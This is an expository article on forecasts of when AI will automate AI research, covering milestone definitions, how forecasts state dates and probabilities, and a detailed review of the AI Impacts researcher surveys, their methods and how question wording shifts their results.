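# Forecasts of when AI will be able to do AI research, and how their timeframes are understood

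## What is being forecast and what a forecast states

Forecasts of AI research automation are estimates of when AI systems will be able to do the work of building AI systems. Researchers give these estimates in surveys, panels of experts and experienced forecasters give numerical answers to set questions, and modellers extrapolate from measured trends. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes AI research and development (AI R&D) as a cycle of choosing research ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. It defines automation as any use of AI to carry out part of that cycle. By that definition, automation is well under way, and forecasters disagree about how far it will go and when.

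The date when AI becomes able to do AI research matters because such AI could speed up its own development, and because the date determines how long governments have to prepare. Better systems would act as a larger and faster research workforce, which would build still better systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term "intelligence explosion" for the case in which this loop produces years of advances in months or less. Several things could slow the loop: new ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed, but on balance they think it makes radical acceleration possible. They also argue that governments would have to prepare beforehand, because progress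 would be too fast for ordinary policymaking.

### The milestones, from weakest to strongest

The least demanding milestone is an assistant that works under human direction, and AI companies already have it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of six automation levels, from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At AL3, called "AI collaborates", AI agents do large parts of the work under close human direction, while people make the decisions and combine the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, puts more than 90 percent of its work at AL3 or above.

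METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that human researchers were still in control and that much of the recent speedup came from their use of AI as a research assistant. In a response reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish took METR to conclude that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

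The automated coder is a milestone used by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it as an AI so useful that the leading AI company, if forced to choose, "would rather fire its human software engineers" than stop using AI to write code. An AI could meet this definition while the company keeps every engineer, because people and AI together may still get more done than AI alone. The group's older definition, in *AI Futures Model* (2025), sounds stronger because the automated coder replaces a project's entire coding staff, but a footnote explains that this means much the same comparison, between AI without human coders and human coders without AI.

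The group's previous milestone, the superhuman coder, was much harder to reach. Working alone, it had to match a company with 30 times as many coders, each as good as the company's best coder and 30 times faster. Dates for the two milestones are therefore not interchangeable, though both concern "automating coding".

Coding is only part of research. Researchers also have to set the direction, choose experiments and learn from them, a skill the AI Futures Project calls research taste. A superhuman AI researcher has this skill as well as coding ability. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places this milestone roughly at the point where a company would rather replace all its human researchers with automated ones than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. That team may be much better than the company's own staff.

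METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts when AI R&D will be 99 percent automated. Its model does not separate research taste from software engineering, so this milestone has no exact counterpart among the AI Futures Project's milestones. Its author considers the result relevant to when an automated coder or a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

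The AI Impacts surveys, which began in 2016, use broader definitions. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked about four occupations: AI researcher, truck driver, surgeon and retail salesperson. They counted an occupation as fully automatable once machines, without human help, could do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". It is debatable whether this is a higher bar than the superhuman AI researcher. The definition explicitly requires machines to cost less than humans and work unaided, but it does not specify which human workers they must beat, so a respondent who pictures a typical researcher has an easier milestone in mind than one who pictures the best in the field.

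In the same surveys, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people can and at a lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when "all occupations are fully automatable", meaning that people could build machines to do any job better and at lower cost than human workers. For both, Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a juror.

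HLMI and FAOL both cover surgery and house wiring as well as research, so a forecast of either is only indirectly a forecast of automated AI research. Grace and colleagues point out that an occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so it would seem that FAOL should arrive with HLMI or soon after. Respondents nonetheless put FAOL decades later, which is the main reason to treat it as the more demanding milestone. The AI Futures Project's nearest equivalent, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks but excludes physical work.

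One further milestone concerns the pace of progress rather than what a system can do, so it does not fit on this ladder. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its own models, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and when automation of AI R&D plausibly explains the change. Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study, thinks the company has already crossed it. If she is right, Anthropic reached a milestone about automated research while human researchers were still in charge.

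### Feasibility and use

In the HLMI and FAOL questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption." For a list of narrower tasks, they defined a task as feasible if one of the labs with the most resources could build a system for it in under a year if it chose to. By this definition, a task can become feasible months before any system performs it, and can remain feasible indefinitely even if nobody builds one. Similarly, a forecast of when robot surgery will be feasible could be correct even if patients refused robot surgeons for a generation.

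The AI Futures Project's definitions fall between feasibility and adoption. The automated coder has to exist and be good enough that a company would rather rely on it than on its own engineers, but the company does not have to act on that preference.

Pistillo and colleagues count the handoff of AI research to AI agents as complete only when the agents have both the capability and the authority to do the work, review it and make the decisions, with no human involvement. Decision-making is the least advanced of these. People still set the higher-level directions and approve the steps that would be hard to reverse. A company might therefore have a superhuman AI researcher but keep humans in charge of it, which would fulfill a forecast of the capability but not a forecast of the handoff.

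There is also a dispute about how well test results measure ability. Chan, Padarath and colleagues caution that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) concentrate on software engineering, and that scores on them may not translate into productivity at work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmark charts imply, and that the gap is growing. He uses little data from Anthropic, the only company that METR's study covered. But METR's headline figure, which The Indian Express gives as scores rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, is also a benchmark measure, so it does not rebut his argument.

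### The four parts of a forecast

A complete forecast has a milestone, a date, a probability and a condition. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that the superhuman AI researcher (milestone) would likely (probability) arrive in 2027 (date), assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown (condition). "Likely" is imprecise, but for TED-AI they gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of arrival before 2028.

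Two people who name the same year may expect quite different things if they don't state the milestone. In a November 2026 post, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists some of the events that people mean by "timelines": an AI with particular capabilities, an impact in the physical world, humans dropping out of AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible AI takeover, and human extinction. These events could be years apart. Even a named milestone can be too vague to check. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to piece together the phrase's meaning from several places before working out what would prove the prediction false.

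Chan, Padarath and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, in 2025 as expecting an automated AI researcher in "a few years". He gives a milestone but no definite date, so no particular year would show him to be wrong. They also report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects one "by 2028". That is more precise, but it could mean before 2028 begins or before it ends, and OpenAI's stated target of March 2028 would meet only the later deadline. A company's target also differs from a forecast, since a company can aim for a date it thinks it has a one-in-four chance of meeting.

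Leaving out the probability can make near-agreement look like conflict. Mowshowitz disagrees with Lifland and colleagues about whether a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027, and puts the chance under 50 percent, "but not so far under 50%". The two sides would give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, but their probabilities may be close. Mowshowitz, too, thinks a plan that assumes a later date is a bad one.

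The condition is the part of a forecast most easily left out, and it can matter a great deal when industry leaders are openly discussing a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60 percent chance in 2027 if nobody slows down and a 10 percent chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown 30 percent likely. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10, or 45 percent. She could truthfully call the milestone likely if nobody slows down, but less likely than not overall. Conditions can also differ between questions that look alike. For HLMI, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", but they gave no such instruction for FAOL.

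### Median, mode and mean

A forecast of a single year summarizes a range of dates that the forecaster considers possible. The median is the date by which she gives the milestone a 50 percent chance of having arrived. Similarly, the 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates by which she gives it a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance. The mode is the date she considers most likely, and the mean is the average of all the dates, weighted by probability.

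These would coincide if the spread were symmetrical (with a single peak), but waiting times seldom are. A milestone cannot arrive before today, while it can always take decades longer than anyone expected. A common way to represent this is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows the ordinary bell curve. It needs two numbers, the median wait *m* and a spread, sigma (σ). The mode is then *m* × e^(−σ²) and the mean is *m* × e^(σ²/2). With a median of 6 years and a sigma of 0.8, counted from January 2027, the results are:

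| Summary of the belief | Wait in years | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 2.2 | early 2029 | 10% |
| Mode | 3.2 | early 2030 | 21% |
| Median | 6.0 | January 2033 | 50% |
| Mean | 8.3 | spring 2035 | 66% |
| 90th percentile | 16.7 | autumn 2043 | 90% |

The same person with the same belief can answer "2030", "2033" or "2035", depending on whether she gives the mode, the median or the mean. In this example, she thinks the odds are nearly four to one that the milestone will not have arrived by the mode. A small chance of a very long wait makes the mean later, and any chance that the milestone never arrives leaves it with no finite value. The median is still finite as long as she thinks "never" is less than 50 percent likely.

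Real forecasts can be more lopsided than this example. Eli Lifland's overall timelines forecast in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post had its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile but more than fifty years before the 90th.

The choice between mode and median also determined the year in the title of *AI 2027*. While the group was writing the scenario, Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the group kept 2027 because he still considered it the most likely year and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians later in the 2020s or in the early 2030s.

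A scenario writer can arrive at a date even earlier than the mode. In the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one commenter observes that a scenario tends to run too fast if its writer asks at each step what is most likely to happen next, because the delays at each step add up. For example, a scenario might have two independent stages, each most likely to last one year but with some chance of lasting much longer. If the length of each stage follows a gamma distribution with a shape of 2 and a scale of one year, the most likely total is three years, but adding the most likely length of each stage gives only two.

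Few respondents could draw a whole curve of this kind on request, so researchers ask for a few points and fit a curve to them. In a fixed-years question, respondents give the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each of several dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in the surveys by Grace and colleagues. In a fixed-probabilities question, they give the number of years until the milestone reaches each of several probabilities, which are 10, 50 and 90 percent in the same surveys.

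## Repeated surveys of AI researchers

The longest record of what AI researchers expect comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. It has asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences almost the same questions four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024, and published the results of the last wave in September 2026. Because the wording hardly changed, differences in the forecast dates between waves reflect changes in what people think or in who answered. Only a handful of the questions concern AI research, and the answers to those are hard to reconcile with the rest.

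### How AI Impacts runs the survey

AI Impacts selects researchers who have recently published at chosen venues, rather than picking experts by reputation, and writes to them individually. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and in 2022 the project wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published there. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 of the addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15 percent) replied.

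The December 2024 wave used the same six venues. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and 2,052 people replied, about 10 percent. The team then removed people it had invited by mistake, almost a quarter of those who replied, which left 1,580. Grace and colleagues describe no such step for 2023, so the 2023 sample may include some people invited by mistake. More people answered in 2023 by the project's own figures, so AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* cannot be right to call the 2024 wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time.

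A response rate of 10 or 15 percent is ordinary for a survey of this kind. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26 percent and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10 percent. A later survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers had a response rate of 4 percent.

A low response rate biases the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't, and the project tries to prevent this by offering payment and keeping the invitation vague. In 2023 Grace and colleagues first tested payment on two pilot groups, each 5 percent of the list, offering one group $50 or an equivalent donation to charity and the other nothing. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The invitation described the subject only as the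 future of AI progress, so that people's views about AI risk would not influence whether they answered.

Each respondent gets only a random selection of the questions, so the number of people who answer a given question is often much smaller than the total number of respondents. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered the one about full automation of labor (FAOL). Each narrower task got about 250 estimates.

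Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, in either the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities format. To turn these answers into one date, Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each respondent's three points, then average the curves. If F<sub>i</sub>(t) is respondent *i*'s probability of arrival by year *t*, the aggregate forecast is F(t) = (1/n) Σ F<sub>i</sub>(t), and the 50 percent date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5. The two formats produce quite different dates, and the published figure gives them equal weight.

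In 2023, 196 people gave a milestone a lower probability of being reached by a later year than by an earlier one, and Grace and colleagues discarded these inconsistent answers. Some people wrote a calendar year when the question asked for a number of years. Others wrote "never", which the team entered as 100 million years.

Grace and colleagues have also kept the questions fixed, even preserving an error from an earlier wave so that the waves would stay comparable. The error is that the longest horizon in the fixed-years format is 40 years for HLMI but 50 for most milestones.

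### The dates by wave

In the table below, the dates up to 2023 are those of Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 dates are from Portfolio.

| Wave | Venues | Respondents | HLMI, 50% date | FAOL, 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 2061 | about 2138 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | six venues | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | same six venues | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

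Other accounts differ from some of these figures. Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 wave, as does *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), which first reported the results. Later changes to the code and data cleaning moved the result by a year, although the survey answers stayed the same.

The 2016 survey gives two dates for a 50 percent chance of FAOL. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on this first wave, reports a median answer of 100 years, which means 2116. Averaging the curves instead gives a date of about 2138. The averaged date from the 2023 survey is also 2116, so a reader who compared it with the 2016 median could mistakenly conclude that opinion had not moved in seven years.

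The HLMI date moved one year between 2016 and 2022, then thirteen years in the fourteen months to the next wave. The wider choice of venues does not seem to explain the jump. Where Grace and colleagues checked, the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML had similar opinions to the full sample. Events between the waves, including the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, are a more likely explanation. If so, researchers were reacting to products that everyone could see, and their expertise had given them little advance notice.

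When a forecast moves earlier, the change looks larger if it is reported in years remaining instead of as a date. Researchers surveyed in 2016 forecast high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 45 years, and those surveyed in 2024 forecast it in 18, which is 27 years less. But eight years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date moved 19 years, from 2061 to 2042. Grace's 2022 post likewise describes the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, although the date had moved by only two years.

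The forecast date for FAOL has moved less steadily. It moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and then another 18 years earlier. Grace and colleagues tested the drop between 2022 and 2023 among respondents given the fixed-probabilities format and found it statistically significant (p = 0.005). Nobody has explained why FAOL comes so much later than HLMI in every wave. It is also hard to interpret a shift of decades in a date that is still more than seventy years away.

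The dates for a 10 percent chance are much earlier, and for HLMI they were 2029 in the 2022 wave and 2027 in the 2023 wave. This two-year shift is similar in proportion to the thirteen-year shift in the 50 percent date. Measured from the year of each survey, the wait until a 10 percent chance fell from seven years to four, and the wait until a 50 percent chance fell from 38 years to 24, so both shrank by roughly 40 percent. For FAOL, the 10 percent date in the 2023 wave was 2037, which was later than in 2016 even though the 50 percent date was earlier. The group had therefore become less inclined to expect full automation either very soon or very late.

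These dates are averages of very different opinions. Grace and colleagues note that their 2023 estimate is more precise than the 2022 one because more people answered, although the predictions themselves had not converged. They also asked respondents how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Forty-four percent said "not much", 46 percent "a moderate amount" and 10 percent "a lot".

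Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less than the forecast for HLMI. Grace and colleagues had also asked about 32 of their 39 tasks in earlier waves. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates moved earlier for 21 of these tasks and later for 11, with an average change of one year earlier. The shift was smaller partly because a task expected within ten years cannot move thirteen years earlier, as HLMI did. But that does not explain why about a third of the tasks moved later. Answers to the broad question may reflect a general mood about AI, while the narrow questions make people think about what a particular system can and cannot do.

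### The questions about AI research

Three of the 39 tasks in the 2023 wave involved AI research. The easiest was for AI to download an open-source large language model and fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose) without human help. Respondents gave at least a 50 percent chance that this would be feasible by 2028. They expected AI to need 12 years, until 2035, to be able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper, and 19 years, until 2042, to be able to do the research for such a paper and write it.

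The group expected AI to do most of the other tasks sooner. Grace and colleagues list only six tasks that the group expected to take more than ten years (one sentence of their paper says four), including the two machine-learning paper tasks. The others were working out the equations that govern a virtual world (12 years), wiring a new house (17), proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals (22) and solving a famous open problem in mathematics (27). The researchers expected AI to be able to write a machine-learning paper slightly later than it could wire a house and slightly before it could prove publishable theorems.

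These tasks have no long series of forecasts comparable to the one for HLMI. Fine-tuning a large language model, for instance, would have meant little to a respondent in 2016.

The forecast dates for tasks come in a sensible order: fine-tuning by 2028, replication in 2035, an original paper in 2042 and every task of every kind (HLMI) in 2047. But on the chart of the 2023 results, the 50 percent date for full automation of the occupation "AI researcher" appears to come after the date for HLMI. Taken literally, the definitions rule this out, because HLMI covers every task, including everything an AI researcher does at work.

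The question's placement may explain some of the delay. Grace and colleagues put it in the block of questions leading up to FAOL. That block lacks the HLMI question's instruction to assume that science continues undisrupted. Whatever makes the FAOL forecasts so late could therefore make this one later too.

Respondents may also have had their own jobs in mind. Someone who does research every day can think of many parts of it that would be hard to automate, but probably can't do the same for surgery. The answers to another question in the same block are consistent with this. Grace and colleagues asked people to name an occupation that would be among the last to become fully automatable, and sorted the replies into standard job categories. The largest category was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, health care with 56 and management with 49. But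 these respondents had just answered a question about AI researchers, which could have prompted them to think of that job.

People also skipped the "AI researcher" question more than any other. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96 percent of those shown an ordinary question answered it, compared with 90 percent for this one. Too few people skipped it to explain the late date. They may have skipped it simply because it is awkward to answer about one's own job.

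Of all the survey items, producing an original paper comes closest to what forecasters now mean by automated AI research. It is easier than the work of a superhuman AI researcher, since a system could produce one good paper and still be unable to run a leading company's research. In 2023 the surveyed researchers put the paper milestone in 2042, while Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The last wave's HLMI date, also 2042, does little to narrow this difference because HLMI is a broader milestone.

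### Whether automated research would set off an intelligence explosion

Survey respondents also estimate how likely it is that one argument for an intelligence explosion is broadly correct. The argument is that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

In the first wave, 12 percent of respondents put the chance that the argument is correct above 80 percent, 17 percent put it between 61 and 80 percent, and 21 percent thought it was about even. Another 24 percent called the argument unlikely to be correct, and 26 percent called it quite unlikely, meaning a chance of 20 percent or less. The sample was split almost evenly between those who answered "about even" or higher and those who answered lower. The median answer was "about even" in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

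Respondents also estimated what would happen after HLMI arrives. In all three waves, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80 percent chance within thirty years. The median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after HLMI was 10 percent in every wave. For thirty years after HLMI, it was 50 percent in 2016 and 60 percent in the two later waves.

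Giving the argument an even chance of being right can be consistent with giving a rapid speedup a 20 percent chance. The argument is only that the loop *could* cause a speedup, and it allows up to five years. A respondent can accept that and still expect something to prevent the speedup. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion overall but took the possibility seriously.

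Researchers' answers about what would follow human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, although their forecast date for HLMI itself moved 14 years earlier.

The answers are limited evidence about automated AI research. About 300 people answered each of these questions in 2023, and two of the three questions measure time from HLMI. If AI takes over AI research some years before HLMI, much of the acceleration could happen in those years and would not show up in the answers to those two questions.

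Another question in the 2023 survey bears on the same dispute, although Grace and colleagues did not ask it for that reason. They asked respondents to estimate how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with only half as much of various inputs. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that less effort by researchers and less progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least.

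Automated researchers would mainly add to research effort, so these answers suggest that computing power would limit the loop. The evidence is weak, because losing half the researchers differs from gaining a thousand times as many, and respondents thought that every input had mattered substantially. Implausibly many people also answered "0%" or "100%", so Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

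### A survey in 2019 and a poll in October 2026

Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up survey in 2019, between the first two AI Impacts waves (2016 and 2022), and published it in 2022. They reworded many of the questions and changed the definition of HLMI, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) compares its results with the 2016 wave and treats much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable.

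The most recent answers come from a small poll by Cybernews, an online publication. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, reports that 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI answered online between 1 and 9 October 2026. One question was about recursive self-improvement, in which a system helps create a better version of itself and the new version continues the process with less human involvement. Of the respondents, 26.2 percent said this already exists, 21.4 percent expected it within two years, 35 percent thought it would take between three and 25 years, and 2.9 percent said it would never happen.

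So nearly half of them thought that self-improving AI was already here or would be by October 2028. Cybernews counted people, while AI Impacts averages probabilities, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that timelines have shortened sharply since the last AI Impacts wave. The two methods can give different figures for the same group. If half of a group is sure that a milestone is two years away and the other half gives it a one-in-five chance by then, the poll figure is 50 percent and the averaged probability is 60 percent.

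The definition is also loose because it does not specify how much human involvement may remain. Reasonable people could disagree about whether self-improvement has already begun with the AI agents that work under human direction at AI companies. About as many respondents (22.3 percent) said that artificial general intelligence already exists, so some of them may have undemanding standards for such milestones.

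The poll was also small. The 26.2 percent who said that self-improving AI exists were 27 of 103 respondents, and even in a perfectly random sample of that size, the figure would have a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The poll also accepted researchers who had written preprints, which are papers that no journal or conference has reviewed, so it drew on a broader group than the AI Impacts surveys do. It is evidence that many researchers now think self-improving AI exists or is close, but it is too small and too different in method from those surveys to show how fast that view has spread.

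### Who answered, and when

AI Impacts recruits through published papers, and leading AI companies have been publishing less and less at the venues it uses. According to Portfolio, the 2024 team thinks researchers at these companies are probably under-represented as a result. These researchers probably know the most about automated AI research, because they see unreleased models and internal results. If they also share their leaders' expectation of faster progress than most experts foresee, having too few of them in the sample makes the survey dates too late.

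The surveys could also be biased in the opposite direction, toward dates that are too early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, raises the possibility that surveys of AI researchers over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, since pessimists are less likely to make a career in it. A higher response rate would not fix this, because the bias would come from who becomes an AI researcher.

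AI Impacts has checked for some other distortions. People who did their undergraduate studies in Asia were 84 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than those who studied elsewhere. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

Critics have mainly worried that people alarmed about AI are more likely to respond. To test this, the project looked only at respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and found that they gave the same median risk of human extinction or a similar disaster as everyone else. This is good evidence about the extinction question, but it doesn't show whether people who are more eager to respond also expect AI sooner. Grace and colleagues did look for response bias more generally, and found none that would affect the results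 much.

The age of the answers is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a current forecast. The latest ones date from December 2024 and were 21 months old when AI Impacts published them. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored several groups' predictions against the 18 months to October 2026 and found that AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred. Even people with very short timelines have shortened them further. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave a 50 percent chance that the superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. By November, after METR's study of Anthropic, he shared his colleagues' forecast of 2027.

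The December 2024 respondents had none of this evidence. We can't tell from their answers how much they would change their forecasts today, but the change could be large. The last time researchers had fourteen months of surprising progress to consider, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their forecast for HLMI moved thirteen years earlier.

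## How question wording and aggregation change survey answers

Survey estimates of AI timelines depend heavily on how the survey team words the questions and combines the answers. AI Impacts designed its surveys so that some of these effects can be measured. In the 2023 wave, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was twice as long with one answer format as with the other, and asking about occupations instead of tasks made the wait almost four times as long.

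### Asking for a probability or for a year

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half the respondents to the fixed-years format, in which they gave probabilities for set years, and half to the fixed-probabilities format, in which they gave years for set probabilities. Each person kept the same format throughout. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have had similar beliefs, so a large difference between their answers must come from the format.

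The 837 people in the fixed-years group put the 50 percent point for HLMI 34 years away, and the 875 in the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away. The published date of 2047 therefore combines dates of roughly 2057 and 2040. The fixed-years format also gave later dates in 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports the same effect among non-experts, who answered similar questions on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, while the team was preparing the 2016 survey.

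The two formats produced answers 17 years apart, a larger gap than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between the 2022 and 2023 waves. That shift is still real, because both waves used both formats. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

The difference was already there before anyone fitted a curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the 2023 survey that AI Impacts published, lists the raw answers. These are the medians for HLMI and for full automation of labor (FAOL):

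| Milestone | Fixed-probabilities group: years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Fixed-years group: chance within 10 years, 20 years and the longest period offered |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30%, 50% (40 years) |
| FAOL | 40, 70, 100 | 0%, 2%, 10% (50 years) |

At least half of the fixed-probabilities group thought HLMI had at least a 50 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. In the fixed-years group, the median probability was only 30 percent for 20 years and did not reach 50 percent until 40 years. The effect can be larger for single occupations. For retail salespeople, the fixed-years group gave a median probability of 50 percent for 2043, while about 85 percent of the fixed-probabilities group thought the probability would reach 50 percent by then.

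Some accounts of the survey list the years offered as 10, 20 and 50, and others list them as 10, 20 and 40, because of the old mistake in the HLMI question. In this format, HLMI and FAOL can be compared directly only at 10 and 20 years.

Grace and colleagues report the format effect without explaining it. People who are unsure may give answers closer to 50 percent when they have to state a probability. That could explain the low fixed-years answers at 40 years, but it would also have raised the answers at 10 years, and those were low too. The median answer at 10 years was 10 percent, a probability that the fixed-probabilities group expected after only five years.

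The list of years may also act as a hint. Someone who sees periods of up to 40 or 50 years may infer that the milestone belongs somewhere in that range, whereas someone filling in an empty box may write a small round number. If so, the shorter list for HLMI would have made its dates slightly earlier than a 50-year list would have. The team did not test this, which would have required giving different groups different lists of years for the same milestone.

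Random assignment shows that the format changes the answers, but it can't show which format is more accurate, and AI Impacts says it does not know which is. Giving the two formats equal weight is reasonable when nobody knows which is better, but it is not based on evidence about accuracy.

### Asking about tasks or occupations

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is larger still, at about 77 years in the 2016 wave, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the survey team still finds the size of the gap unclear after the latest wave and thinks differences in definition and wording may explain part of it.

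The same gap appears in the raw answers within each format. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median time to a 50 percent chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. In the fixed-years group, the median chance within 20 years was 30 percent for HLMI and 2 percent for FAOL. Neither mixing formats nor fitting curves can explain these differences.

The few "never" answers, which the team entered as 100 million years, cannot account for the gap either. In the fixed-probabilities group, the mean answer for a 50 percent chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. If even 1 percent of the group had answered "never", those answers alone would have raised the mean to a million years.

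*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats the gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) as a framing effect, a difference caused by wording alone. The gap is puzzling because the survey's definition of HLMI covers every task. But the paper quotes a much weaker definition, in which HLMI is a system that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. A long wait between HLMI and FAOL would be unsurprising under that definition.

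Some researchers doubt that the two milestones are the same. In the January 2024 preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues call the relationship between tasks and occupations debatable. A respondent might think a machine could do each of a nurse's tasks separately but not combine them over a working day. Combining them is arguably a task too, though, and it is hard to see why machines would need another half-century to do it.

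The preprint lists several other possible explanations, none of which the survey tested. The easiest to examine with the published figures is that only the HLMI question included the condition that science continues undisrupted, so respondents to the FAOL question could allow for wars, bans or collapse.

Suppose disruption explains the whole gap, and HLMI and FAOL would otherwise arrive together. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the published curves, the chance of arrival by 2110 is 80 percent for HLMI and 50 percent for FAOL, so disruption would have to prevent automation until then with probability 1 − 50/80, or about 38 percent. By 2051 the chance of arrival is slightly over 50 percent for HLMI and 20 percent for FAOL, so the probability that disruption was still preventing automation in that year would have to be about 60 percent. Respondents would have to think it more likely than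 not that a disaster or a ban would stop progress within three decades, and also that progress would often resume later. Some may well think so, but this view seems too pessimistic to explain the whole gap.

The questions just before FAOL could also have affected the answers. Respondents had just been asked about the four occupations and about one that would be among the last to become automatable, so they reached FAOL with a specific and difficult job in mind. Nothing comparable preceded the HLMI question, so respondents could answer it from a general impression of AI progress.

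Based on earlier tests of the questions, Grace and colleagues also suspect that respondents interpreted the two milestones differently. "Occupations" may have made them think of physical work, and "tasks" of work at a computer. Some may also have answered the FAOL question as if it were about when employers would replace people, although the definition excluded adoption.

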